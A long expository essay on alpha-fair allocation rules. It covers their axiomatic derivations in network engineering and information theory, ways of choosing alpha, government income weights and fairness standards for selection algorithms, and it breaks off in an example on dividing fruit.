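Another derivation places its axiom on the rates a network allocates, instead of on a ranking or an index. If every link's capacity doubles, every flow's rate must double, and likewise for any other factor. In *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012) proved that on many networks, a rule that maximises a sum of utilities satisfies this axiom only if it is alpha-fair, possibly with unequal weights for the flows. They had a practical motive, because engineers often describe Internet traffic and capacity as multiplying from year to year, and a rule that satisfies the axiom would keep dividing the network in the same proportions.

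### Doubling the two links

Suppose both links of the two-link network have capacity C, so that the long flow runs at rate x and each short flow at C − x. If every flow has the exponential utility −e^(−x), a little extra rate adds utility at e^(−x) per unit. Each unit for the long flow takes one from both short flows, so the best x satisfies

e^(−x) = 2 × e^(−(C − x))

Taking logarithms gives x = (C − ln 2)/2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Below that capacity, the long flow gets nothing.

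| Capacity of each link | Long flow, exponential | Its share of each link | Long flow, alpha = 1 | Long flow, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.65 | 47% | 3.33 | 4.14 |

When capacity rises from 1 to 2, all the alpha-fair rates double, but under the exponential rule the long flow's rate more than quadruples while each short flow's rate rises by only 59 percent.

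The axiom also covers growth in traffic. If the number of flows on every route doubles while the links stay the same, each flow gets what it would have got on links with half the capacity. The axiom therefore requires each route to keep the same total. The exponential rule fails this requirement too. On links of capacity 2, a single long flow gets 0.65, but if every route has two flows, the two long flows get only 0.31 between them, so the long route loses more than half its total.

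### From the axiom to the formula

In Borst and colleagues' model, flows on the same route share its capacity equally. Each route has its own utility function, which must be increasing, differentiable and strictly concave. The main proof is about networks like the one above, where a long route crosses two or more links and each link also has a short route of its own.

At the best allocation on two links, the long flow's marginal utility (the utility it gains per unit of extra rate) equals the sum of the short flows' marginal utilities. Call the short flows' values p_1 and p_2, so that the long flow's is p_1 + p_2. Now multiply all capacities by a. By the axiom, every rate is a times as large, and the new marginal utilities must balance in the same way. If φ_r turns a flow's old marginal utility on route r into its new one, then

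φ_0(p_1 + p_2) = φ_1(p_1) + φ_2(p_2)

where route 0 is the long one. Varying the number of flows on each route can make p_1 and p_2 any positive numbers. Letting p_2 shrink to zero shows that φ_0 and φ_1 are the same function, and letting p_1 shrink shows the same for φ_0 and φ_2. This single function turns sums into sums, and since it is increasing, it can only be multiplication by a constant.

So multiplying every rate by a must multiply every marginal utility by the same number. The only decreasing functions that behave this way for every a are w_r × x^(−alpha), with alpha above zero. Alpha must be the same for all routes, but the weight w_r can differ. These are the marginal utilities of the weighted alpha-fair formula.

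The same equation shows why the exponential fails. At capacity 1, the long flow's marginal utility of 0.86 balances the short flows' 0.43 each. Doubling all the rates would square these values, to 0.74 for the long flow and 0.18 for each short flow. The long flow would then gain more from an extra unit than the short flows would lose together, so the doubled rates are not optimal.

Borst and colleagues extend the result to any connected network with at least two links where every link has a route that uses only that link. The proof applies once all routes are emptied except one long route and the single-link routes along it. They conjecture that the result holds for every network. On a single link, it can hold only for the rates, not for the utility function, because flows that share a utility function get the same rates whichever function it is.

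### Conditions the proof needs

The theorem assumes that the network maximises a sum with one term per flow, whereas the derivation from six axioms proves it. Without this assumption, many other rules qualify. For example, the rank-weighted versions of the alpha-fair formula also double every rate when capacity doubles.

The proof also requires marginal utility to take every positive value, growing without bound as a flow's allocation approaches zero and falling toward zero as the allocation grows. The exponential's marginal utility never exceeds 1, so the theorem does not cover it, but the direct calculation above excludes it.

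The derivation needs this condition. If every flow has utility 2x − e^(−x), its marginal utility always lies between 2 and 3. Giving the long flow one unit adds at most 3 to total utility, but taking a unit from each short flow subtracts more than 4. The long flow therefore gets nothing at any capacity, and each short flow gets a whole link. All the rates scale exactly in proportion to capacity, even though the utility function is not alpha-fair.

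The axiom must also be tested with more than one set of flows. Suppose the marginal utility is 1/x multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × sin(2π × log₂ x), a small wave that repeats whenever x doubles. With one flow per route and equal links, each short flow runs at exactly twice the long flow's rate, so all three are at the same point in the wave. The long flow therefore gets a third of each link at every capacity, just as under proportional fairness. If one short route has twice as many flows as the other, the long flow's share varies with capacity. An operator who saw rates double each time capacity doubled could not conclude from that alone that the rule was alpha-fair.

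Borst and colleagues prove a companion result for rankings. They call a network's utility function iso-elastic if multiplying all rates by the same number never changes how it ranks states of the network, including states with different numbers of flows. The term comes from the economics of risk, where Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt described people whose willingness to take a bet does not change when all the amounts are multiplied by the same number. Among functions that measure average utility per flow, the iso-elastic ones are exactly the weighted alpha-fair ones.

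At alpha = 1, that statement holds only if the weights are equal. Suppose one state has a single flow with weight 2 at rate 2, and another has a single flow with weight 1 at rate 5. Their scores are 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 and ln 5 = 1.61, so the second state is better. Multiplying both rates by ten changes the scores to 5.99 and 3.91, which makes the first state better. The theorem about chosen rates still holds because it compares allocations among a fixed set of flows, where multiplying all the rates by the same factor adds the same constant to every score.

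### What proportional growth is worth as ethics

In the published version of the paper, Borst and colleagues conclude that a protocol robust to relative growth in capacity and use "ought to" maximise a weighted alpha-fair function. This "ought" depends on wanting that robustness, and an engineer has good reason to want it. With a fixed exponential utility, a thousandfold increase in capacity would raise the long flow's share from 15 percent to almost 50 percent, so the network would move very close to max-min fairness without anyone choosing that change.

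Users might accept the axiom too, because nobody loses from a uniform upgrade and everyone can know in advance what it will bring. But when capacity rises from 1 to 2, the exponential rule gives every flow half a unit more, whereas proportional fairness gives the long flow a third of a unit more and each short flow two thirds. A user of the long flow could ask why the slowest flow should gain least. The argument from units cannot settle this earlier dispute over whether flows should gain equal percentages or equal amounts.

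The capacity axiom is closely related to scale invariance. If only two allocations were available, the choice between them would show how the rule ranked them, and requiring the same choice after both were doubled would be scale invariance. Borst and colleagues use such two-option sets in another theorem, which adds an axiom about how many flows to admit. Real networks offer a whole range of allocations, so their theorem about networks assumes less about the ranking. But someone who rejects scale invariance because real growth should change the priorities has the same reason to reject the capacity axiom.

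An operator who likes the exponential formula can also keep the shares fixed by using −e^(−x/C) and updating the link capacity C after each upgrade. The long flow then gets 15 percent of each link at every capacity. The theorem excludes this because it assumes that the utility functions stay the same as the network grows. That assumption is convenient for a protocol running on millions of machines, but it isn't a principle of fairness.

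*Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves* (1971) describes a similar result about household spending as "well known". If a person's utility is a sum over goods, and purchases of every good rise in proportion to total spending, the utility function belongs to the "Bergson family" of powers and logarithms. The paper calls proportional spending a useful simplification for some problems but says it has little merit for analysing demand, even as a first approximation.

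Data flows can depart from proportionality for equally ordinary reasons. Suppose a call is useless below a rate of 0.1 and each flow's utility is log(x − 0.1). The long flow on the two-link network then gets 0.37 at capacity 1 and 0.70 at capacity 2, which is less than double. The minimum takes up a larger share of a slow network than of a fast one, so it makes sense for the proportions to change.

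The axiom also doesn't cover upgrades that favour some links. If only the second link doubles in capacity, proportional fairness raises the long flow from 0.33 to 0.42, which cuts the short flow on the first link from 0.67 to 0.58. Tang, Wang and Low show in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* that even total throughput can fall when one link's capacity grows, or when all links' capacities grow by the same amount. Total throughput always rises when all capacities grow in proportion.

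For example, suppose a long flow crosses four links, each of which also carries its own short flow. One link has capacity 1 and the other three have capacity 10. Under proportional fairness, doubling the smallest link's capacity raises the long flow from 0.46 to 0.84. This leaves less capacity for the short flows on the three large links, and total traffic falls from 29.6 to 29.5.

Even when all capacities grow by the same factor, the axiom does not help choose alpha or the weights. An engineer who wants the long flow to get a rate of 0.1 and one who wants it to get 0.49 can both double that rate when link capacities double, as the axiom requires.

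### Deriving the formula from information theory

Uchida (2007), in *Information Theoretic Aspects of Fairness Criteria in Network Resource Allocation Problems*, looks for the origin of these fairness criteria in divergences. A divergence measures how far apart two lists of positive numbers are. It is zero only if they are identical, but unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the lists swap places. For single numbers m and x, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

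m × ln(m/x) − m + x

Uchida looks for the single rate m with the smallest total divergence from the users' actual rates. For two users with rates of 10 and 40, one measure of divergence gives a total of 10 at m = 20 and about 11.2 at m = 25. The minimum is at 20, the square root of 10 × 40. Two users with rates of 20 each would have the same sum of logarithms as the actual users, so maximising that sum is equivalent to maximising this value of m. Other divergences produce other members of the alpha-fair family.

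| Divergence | m for rates of 10 and 40 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 20 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler, with m and x swapped | 25 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 25 | 0 |
| Neyman's chi-square | 16 | 2 |
| Itakura-Saito | 16 | 2 |

Uchida calls m a "pseudo resource allocation". It is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent income, and the divergence is a new way of calculating it. This supports proportional fairness only if there is an independent reason to choose the Kullback-Leibler divergence and to put m first. The order matters because swapping m and x replaces proportional fairness with maximising the total. Uchida points out that minimising this divergence is closely related to a principle of statistical inference, but a principle for drawing conclusions from data doesn't establish how to divide capacity.

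Uchida's practical example doesn't depend on divergences either. Two wireless stations take turns using the same channel, and one transmits faster than the other. Ordinary calculus shows that a station with speed r should get air-time in proportion to r^((1 − alpha)/alpha). For speeds of 54 and 11 megabits per second, this gives:

| alpha | Air-time of the fast station | Fast station's rate | Slow station's rate |
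|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 100% | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 27 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 31% | 16.8 | 7.6 |
| No bound (limit) | 17% | 9.1 | 9.1 |

At alpha = 1, users get equal air-time, which is a simple standard they could understand and defend. This reason for proportional fairness does not depend on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Uchida and Jim Kurose continued this work in *An Information-Theoretic Characterization of Weighted alpha-Proportional Fairness* (2009), which covers the version with unequal weights. Borst and colleagues list that paper among attempts to derive fairness criteria from axioms. In Uchida's 2007 construction, the weights go into the total divergence, where a user with twice the weight counts twice.

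The 2007 construction works for any increasing, strictly concave utility function, which is the clearest sign that it redescribes the rule. Uchida shows how to build a suitable divergence from the function itself, using a method named after Lev Bregman. With the exponential utility −e^(−x) and rates of 1 and 3, the resulting m is 1.57, and two users at 1.57 have the same total utility as the actual users. Because the construction fits the exponential formula as well as the alpha-fair one, it gives no reason to prefer either.

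Uchida also builds divergences by a method named after Imre Csiszár, which depends on the ratios between m and the users' rates. For the exponential utility, this gives m = 2.01 instead of 1.57. The two methods always agree if and only if the utility is alpha-fair. Doubling all the rates doubles m under Csiszár's method, but under Bregman's method this happens only if the utility is a power or a logarithm. Requiring the methods to agree would therefore single out the alpha-fair family, but only by assuming scale invariance again.

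## What the axioms leave open: the value of alpha

Suppose two people could have utilities of (4, 4) or (1, 16). Both pairs have a product of 16, so they tie at alpha = 1. At any lower alpha, (1, 16) is better, and at any higher alpha, (4, 4) is better. All these rankings satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms do not determine which pair is better.

The axioms leave room for large disagreement about alpha. If one person drops from 4 to 1, the other may need to have as little as 7 to make up for it, or no amount may be enough, depending on alpha.

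| alpha | Second person's utility x at which (1, x) ties with (4, 4) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 34 |
| 1.5 or more | No amount is enough |

### Comparisons on which every alpha agrees

The axioms do settle some comparisons, such as the one between (2, 5, 7) and (3, 4, 8). Moving one unit from the second person to the first turns (2, 5, 7) into (3, 4, 7), which is no worse by the Pigou-Dalton principle. Giving the third person another unit then produces (3, 4, 8), which is better by the Pareto principle. Every alpha-fair ranking therefore ranks (3, 4, 8) above (2, 5, 7).

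All the comparisons of this kind can be found by comparing running totals of utility, added up from the worst-off person to the best-off. For (3, 4, 8) the running totals are 3, 7 and 15, and for (2, 5, 7) they are 2, 7 and 14. If no running total in one list is smaller than its counterpart in the other, and at least one is larger, the first list has generalised Lorenz dominance over the second. Some series of gains, swaps and equalising transfers then leads from the second list to the first. The name comes from Max Lorenz's curve of cumulative income shares. In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed the version that uses amounts instead of shares.

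The test does not rank (4, 4) against (1, 16), because the running totals are 4 and 8 for the first and 1 and 17 for the second. With two people, it ranks every pair on which all alphas agree. With three or more, all alphas can agree on a pair that the test does not rank. The running totals of (2, 3, 8) are 2, 5 and 13, and those of (1, 5, 6) are 1, 6 and 12, so neither list dominates, yet every alpha ranks (2, 3, 8) higher. A rule that counts each unit above 5 as only a tenth of a unit scores them 10.3 and 11.1, and so ranks (1, 5, 6) higher. That rule satisfies every axiom except scale invariance, so anyone who rejects scale invariance can also reject the ranking that all alphas share here.

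On the two-link network, dominance rules out wasting capacity or giving the long flow more than half of each link. It doesn't rank the remaining allocations against each other, because raising the long flow's rate toward one half helps the slowest flow but reduces total throughput. Every long-flow rate strictly between 0 and 1/2 is optimal for some alpha. The axioms therefore exclude allocations that hardly anyone would propose, but don't settle what engineers actually disagree about, which is how much total throughput to give up to help the slowest flow.

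Raising alpha can also reverse a choice and then reverse it back. The list (10, 11, 60) beats (9, 30, 40) when alpha is below about 0.12, because its total is larger. It loses when alpha is between about 0.12 and 5.7, and wins again above that because its worst-off person has more. Someone who favors an alpha of 0 would therefore agree on this choice with someone who favors 10, but not with someone who favors 1.

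### How much one person can lose for another's gain

Chen and Hooker see an "anomaly" in how the formula handles extreme inequality. When alpha is 1 or more, the formula can rate equality no higher than an outcome in which one person has arbitrarily more than the other. Suppose two people both have utility s, and one's utility then rises without limit while the other's falls just enough to keep W constant. At alpha = 1, the poorer person's utility shrinks towards zero. Above 1, the limit on how much gains can count, described earlier, keeps it above s × 2^(1/(1 − alpha)), which is a quarter of s at alpha = 1.5, half at alpha = 2 and 71 percent at alpha = 3.

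Chen and Hooker add that the anomaly doesn't arise when alpha is below 1. That is true only because the poorer person's utility reaches zero first. At alpha = 1/2, (s, s) ties with (0, 4s), so the richer person's utility cannot exceed 4s without making the outcome better than equality. At alpha = 0.9, the tie is with (0, 1,024s). A lower alpha limits the richer person's utility in these ties only because a smaller gain to the richer person is enough to offset the poorer person's loss of everything. Someone troubled by extreme inequality should find that worse.

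Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. They apply the formula to incomes and call the level below which the poorer person's income never falls "protected income". No income is protected when alpha is 1 or less, so they think alpha has to be above 1. They point out that applied research on inequality often uses 0.5 and 1, values that would justify taking all of one person's income to benefit a billionaire.

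Ties of this kind are also hard to avoid. By the Pareto principle, (s, T) is better than (s, s) for every T above s. If the first person's utility then falls gradually to zero, a continuous ranking must either reach a point where the two outcomes tie or still rank (0, T) above (s, s). A critic who finds both results unacceptable has to give up continuity, as leximin does, or the Pareto principle, as max-min fairness does. So the ties are a poor objection to the formula in particular, but they show what a choice of alpha commits one to.

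### Choosing alpha by the largest acceptable sacrifice

Fleurbaey and Zambrano use the ties to find a person's alpha. Ann and Bob start with equal incomes, and Bob's could rise without limit if Ann lost part of hers. The person judges how large a loss to Ann this could justify. If she must keep at least a fraction k of her income, then alpha = 1 − ln 2/ln k.

| Share of her income that Ann must keep | alpha |
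|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 70 |

This partly answers Chen and Hooker's complaint that alpha has no apparent meaning outside the formula. It also makes high values look more reasonable. At alpha = 2, no gain to Bob, however large, can justify taking more than half of what Ann has, and Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard that limit as low. The same value sounds extravagant in the leaky-bucket example that economists usually use to explain alpha, where it is worth taking up to four dollars from one person to give one dollar to someone half as rich, even though the other three are lost.

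They give another example of how the description affects the verdict. Suppose that a percentage gain for a poorer person always justifies an equal percentage loss for a richer one, as long as the two do not change places. Many people who think in percentages would accept this. If their incomes are 10 and 20, the largest such change is a third, which puts both at 13.3. At alpha = 2 this is exactly as good as the original incomes, and at any lower alpha it is worse. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore needs an alpha of at least 2, and so must also accept the leaky bucket that loses three dollars out of four.

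The elicited number depends awkwardly on how many people gain. If k other people's incomes can all rise without limit, Ann keeps a share of (k + 1)^(1/(1 − alpha)).

| alpha | One other person gains | 9 others gain | 999,999 others gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 71% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 84% | 56% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% | 22% |

Letting Ann keep half her income in a city of a million requires an alpha of about 20.9, but at that alpha Bob's gain alone could never justify taking more than 3.4 percent from her. No single alpha fits a person who answers "half" to both questions. A better survey question won't remove this difficulty, which is the earlier one about many small gains and one large loss.

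Fleurbaey and Zambrano also study rules that add up one function of each person's income. They prove that only the alpha-fair rules with alpha above 1 protect one fixed fraction of every income against one person's gain and another fixed fraction against two people's gains. If a rule had to meet only the first requirement, the function could include a repeating wave, like the one in the capacity example. But they doubt that the protected fraction should be the same at every income, because poor people might deserve more protection than rich ones. They propose a rule with a baseline income c that is always safe. In one version, the protected income is the square root of c times Ann's income. With a baseline of $1,000, she would keep $2,000 of $4,000 but only $10,000 of $100,000. Scale invariance excludes the constant c, so a respondent who holds this view has no alpha to elicit.

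### Adding an axiom about one-sided trades

Adding an axiom can also narrow the range. Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann (2026) do this in *Repeated Bilateral Trade* for a platform that sets prices between buyers and sellers. Suppose a seller would part with an item for £20 and a buyer would pay up to £100. At a price of £60, both gain £40. At £100, the seller gains £80 and the buyer gains nothing. The total gain is £80 at any price from £20 to £100, so a platform that considers only the total has no reason to choose one of these prices over another.

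They score a trade by the gain that would be just as good if both parties received it, which is Atkinson's equivalent income applied to gains. The first axiom is that this score comes from summing the same increasing function of each party's gain, and that it varies continuously even where a gain is zero. The second is that the score doubles when both gains double. Together, these two axioms restrict the function to a power or the logarithm, as in the derivation from the six axioms. The third is that the score is zero if one party gets all the gain.

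The last axiom requires alpha to be at least 1. At alpha = 1/2, the trade that gives the seller all £80 is as good as a gain of £20 each, so its score is 20. The score is zero only when alpha is at least 1, because the sum of logarithms or negative powers then falls without bound as one gain approaches zero. Max-min fairness violates the first axiom and appears only as the limit when alpha grows without bound.

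Bachoc and colleagues defend the third axiom by arguing that the score is the total gain multiplied by a measure of how fairly the parties split it, and that a completely unfair split deserves a zero. But they also give zero to no trade at all. Under the axiom, a trade in which the seller gains £80 and the buyer neither gains nor loses is therefore no improvement, which contradicts the Pareto principle as soon as zero gains are allowed. Someone can think the split completely unfair and still prefer it to no trade. Among all divisions of the £80, the one-sided split already has the lowest alpha = 1/2 score, at 20 compared with 40 for the equal split.

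A follow-up paper, *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026), replaces that axiom with the Pigou-Dalton principle and keeps the other two. Every alpha from zero upwards is then allowed again.

The two papers also find a practical difference between alpha below 1 and alpha of 1 or more. The platform never sees what an item is worth to either side, only whether each accepts the price. If buyers' and sellers' valuations are independent, it can learn to set good prices for any alpha of 1 or more. Below 1, some distributions of valuations make this impossible for any learning method, unless one assumes that valuations do not bunch too tightly. An operator might choose alpha = 1 for this reason, which concerns information rather than fairness.

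### Asking the public

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 people in Britain. Respondents rated how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. The survey set the importance of the step from 2 to 3 at 100. The median answers for the later steps were 83, 80, 72, 69, 60, 50 and 49, which fit an alpha of 0.48.

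The estimate was −0.10 among the 21 percent of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them at all, and 0.61 among those who said they made complete sense. Layard and Oparina think the overall figure may therefore understate how much inequality bothers people. The overall estimate also depends on the statistical treatment. Including the fixed first step lowers it to 0.39, and using averages instead of medians raises it to 0.62.

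The kind of question matters more than either. In studies of income inequality, when people are asked whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, their answers usually imply alphas between 0.1 and 0.5. When they are asked to choose between a richer, less equal society and a poorer, more equal one, the values range from 1 to over 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite averages of 2.9 from a sample of students and 3.27 from a representative sample in Ontario. A gain of one unit for one person offsets a loss of about 1.2 units for someone with twice as much at alpha = 0.3, and a loss of about 9.6 units at alpha = 3.27. The same gap appears for life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles over levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising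 someone from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and about 13 in the Cooper study and over 50 in Layard and Oparina's.

The figure of 0.48 also depends on treating the bottom of the questionnaire's scale, 0, as zero utility. On that assumption, the median answers at levels 3 and 9 alone, 83 and 49, give an alpha of 0.48. The same answers would give 0.27 if zero utility were at 2 on the scale, and 0.94 if it were five points below the bottom.

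Applied literally, alpha = 0.48 ranks having one person at 0 and another at 10 above having both at 2.5. The respondents judged only single steps from level 2 upwards, and many of them might have refused this trade. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about large sacrifices, because it comes from judgments about small steps.

Layard and Oparina call the right degree of priority "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer". They want to know the public's view because governments have to make a decision, and they prefer the median because it reflects the median voter. This is a reasonable case for using survey estimates in public policy, but it doesn't help an engineer much, because there is no obvious electorate for the rates of data flows.

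### The price of fairness

One could also choose alpha by what it costs. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, in papers of 2011 and 2012, define the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up. They assume that every party could reach the same maximum utility if the others got nothing, and that mixtures of feasible allocations are feasible. For n parties, the loss is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness. Their general bound gives these figures:

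| alpha | Largest possible loss, 10 parties | Largest possible loss, 100 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 34% | 64% |
| 1 | 47% | 81% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| No bound (limit) | 67% | 96% |

Proportional fairness reaches its bound, a loss of 81 percent, on a larger version of the two-link network. This version has ten links of capacity 1, each with a short flow of its own, and 90 long flows that cross all ten. The total is 10 if the short flows get all the capacity. Proportional fairness gives each long flow 0.01 and each short flow 0.1, for a total of 1.9. Max-min fairness reaches its own bound on the original two links, where it loses a quarter of the maximum total.

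An engineer who refuses to risk losing more than half the total could use alpha = 1 with ten flows, but would need an alpha below 1/2 with a hundred. It is hard to see why slow flows should get less priority just because the network has more users. Before choosing alpha, the engineer could sensibly calculate the actual loss on the network instead of relying on the worst case.

But the measure takes the largest total as its standard, so alpha = 0 always shows no loss. One could equally measure how far the smallest rate falls below its maximum. On the two-link network, proportional fairness puts the total 17 percent below its maximum and the smallest rate a third below its maximum. With alpha = 2, the losses are 21 percent and 17 percent. These figures don't settle the choice of alpha, because the original dispute was about which loss matters more.

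### Income weights in government

Governments have had to choose a value for alpha. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to allow agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. The weight for a group was its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power −1.4. A dollar counted as 2.6 dollars for a household at half the median income and as 0.38 for one at twice the median, so a dollar gained by the first offset about seven lost by the second.

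These are the trade-off rates of the alpha-fair formula at alpha = 1.4, applied to income. But the official reasoning was utilitarian, with the exponent measuring how quickly extra money becomes less useful and the resulting utilities counting equally. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that supports the weights, argues in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) that they make a dollar's worth of impact represent the same welfare whoever receives it. *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects to the "considerable penalty" for people with higher incomes and warns that applying the weights to property losses could be very inefficient.

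The US weights did not last long enough to test either view. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which required the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the revision is no longer in force. The order is about reducing the cost of regulation and contains no argument about the right exponent.

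Britain has moved the other way. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, used an exponent of 1.3 for income weights. A new edition replaced it in February 2026. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's "stronger steer" to consider who gains and loses and to use weights where relevant. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study of how to apply these weights to transport projects.

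HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, but assumes 1.0 for the same quantity when comparing present and future generations. The Treasury has since published the *Green Book discount rate review 2026*. With exponents of 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, an extra £1 for a household at a fifth of the median income counts 5, 8.1, 9.5 and 11.2 times as much as £1 for a median household. A scheme that costs median households £9 for every £1 it gives to such a household would fail at 1.3 and pass at 1.4.

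HM Treasury in effect uses alpha = 0 for life satisfaction. Its *The Green Book 2026* (2026) describes a standard price for a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for a year, wherever that person starts on the scale. Layard and Oparina propose weights that would make the step from 2 to 3 worth about twice the step from 9 to 10. The two policies are consistent if money matters only through its effect on satisfaction, but then setting alpha to zero is an ethical decision that no estimate of the usefulness of money can support.

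### Equal selection rates for different groups

Chen and colleagues hoped that the formula could settle a dispute about algorithms that select people for loans, job interviews or parole. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in a disadvantaged group as in everyone else. Equalised odds requires the same selection rate only among qualified people. Predictive rate parity requires the same proportion of qualified people among those selected from each group. These standards often conflict. For example, the news organisation ProPublica called software used in parole decisions unfair because it violated equalised odds, while the software's maker defended it because it satisfied predictive rate parity.

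Chen and colleagues consider a decision-maker who gives places to the people whose selection raises W most, and ask which standard that choice would meet. Suppose an interview would raise one applicant's utility from 2 to 3, or a disadvantaged applicant's from 1 to 1.7. The first applicant gains more, but under this rule gets the interview only when alpha is below about 0.57. Above that, the disadvantaged applicant gets it.

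They work through three scenarios in which the disadvantaged group starts with lower utility and the benefits of selection are spread evenly over a range.

| Scenario | Benefit, other applicants | Benefit, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job interviews that less often lead to a job for the disadvantaged group | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2. University places that help some disadvantaged students most of all | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 |
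| 3. Mortgages that lead to eviction for some borrowers | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |

In the first scenario, with places for 60 percent of applicants, maximising W selects both groups at the same rate when alpha is 0.833. The second scenario reaches parity at lower values, because maximising the total already favours disadvantaged students who would benefit greatly. At alpha = 1, maximising W typically selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the others. Chen and colleagues infer that demographic parity reflects a fairly modest concern for fairness.

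The third scenario is different because selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group. As alpha grows, the group's selection rate rises toward two thirds but never exceeds it. If the lender has mortgages for 80 percent of applicants, no alpha leads to parity, because parity would require lending to people whom the loan would hurt. The last disadvantaged borrower selected under parity would lose 0.2 units. Under the formula, then, equal lending rates are wrong at every value of alpha if they require harming the borrowers they are meant to help.

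The formula gives less support to the other two standards, equalised odds and predictive rate parity. In the model, the most qualified people in each group benefit most. If there are exactly as many places as qualified applicants, both standards hold only when every qualified person gets a place and nobody else does, so they require nothing beyond accuracy. If there are places for only a quarter of applicants, equalised odds generally require a smaller alpha than demographic parity does. Nearly everyone selected is then qualified, so predictive rate parity is almost automatic.

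Outside cases like the third scenario, the study mostly replaces a disagreement about parity with one about alpha. An employer who wants equal interview rates can choose 0.833, and a critic who wants higher rates for the disadvantaged group can choose 1. Chen and colleagues treat alpha = 1 as a benchmark because it is the most widely defended value. But much of that defence comes from Nash's bargaining axioms, which exclude comparisons between people, and those comparisons are central when one group starts out worse off.

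The alpha at which the disadvantaged applicant gets the interview also depends on the zero of utility, as the choice of borrower did in the mortgage example. Adding one unit to both applicants' utilities would raise this alpha from about 0.57 to about 0.89, so an employer and a critic who agreed on alpha = 0.7 but not on the zero could disagree about who should get the interview.

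## What is being divided: utilities, resources, needs and responsibility

People who agree on the axioms and on alpha still have to decide which quantity to put into the formula. Critics of welfarism object that the framework assumes too much by accepting only a list of numbers as input, before any axiom applies.

Suppose each recipient's utility is the square root of the amount of the resource they receive. Maximising total utility is then the same as applying alpha = 1/2 to the resource. For example, the allocations (4, 4) and (1, 9) tie at alpha = 1/2, and their utilities, (2, 2) and (1, 3), have the same total. In general, applying alpha = a to utility is the same as applying alpha = (1 + a)/2 to the resource, so alpha = 3 for utility corresponds to alpha = 2 for the resource. Only alpha = 1 is the same for both.

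Three engineers could therefore disagree about the two-link network. The first maximises the total rate, which leaves the long flow with nothing. The second maximises total utility and takes utility to be the square root of the rate, which gives the long flow 0.20. The third treats the rate itself as utility but uses alpha = 1/2, which also gives the long flow 0.20. The first two agree on the axioms and on alpha = 0 but want different allocations. The second and third want the same allocation, but only the third gives priority to the worse-off.

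The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) makes a similar point about income. If everyone has the same concave utility function and only total utility counts, an index like Atkinson's reflects the shape of that function, as the US income weights did, rather than an aversion to inequality itself.

Whether a rule satisfies the axioms can also depend on which quantity they are applied to. Suppose a flow at rate x has utility 1 − e^(−x). Maximising total utility satisfies all six axioms when they are applied to utilities. But it ranks lists of rates exactly as the exponential formula does, and that formula violates scale invariance when the axioms are applied to rates. An engineer can therefore defend the exponential formula without rejecting any of the axioms, by saying that the axioms apply to the benefits of data and not to data rates.

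### Grapefruit and avocados

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) tested whether people's judgements depend on what the numbers stand for. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980. Each applicant had five minutes at the end of the entrance examination to answer one question by picking the most just division from a list.

In the first question, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men care only about the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards. Smith should have all the avocados, so only the grapefruit are left to divide. If Jones gets g grapefruit, he has 100g milligrams of the vitamin and Smith has 1,200 − 50g.

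One grapefruit gives Jones twice as much vitamin as it gives Smith. The alpha-fair rule therefore gives Jones grapefruit until his vitamin intake is 2^(1/alpha) times Smith's, or until the grapefruit run out. Two other groups answered the same question with lower figures for Smith. The table shows how many grapefruit each rule gives Jones.

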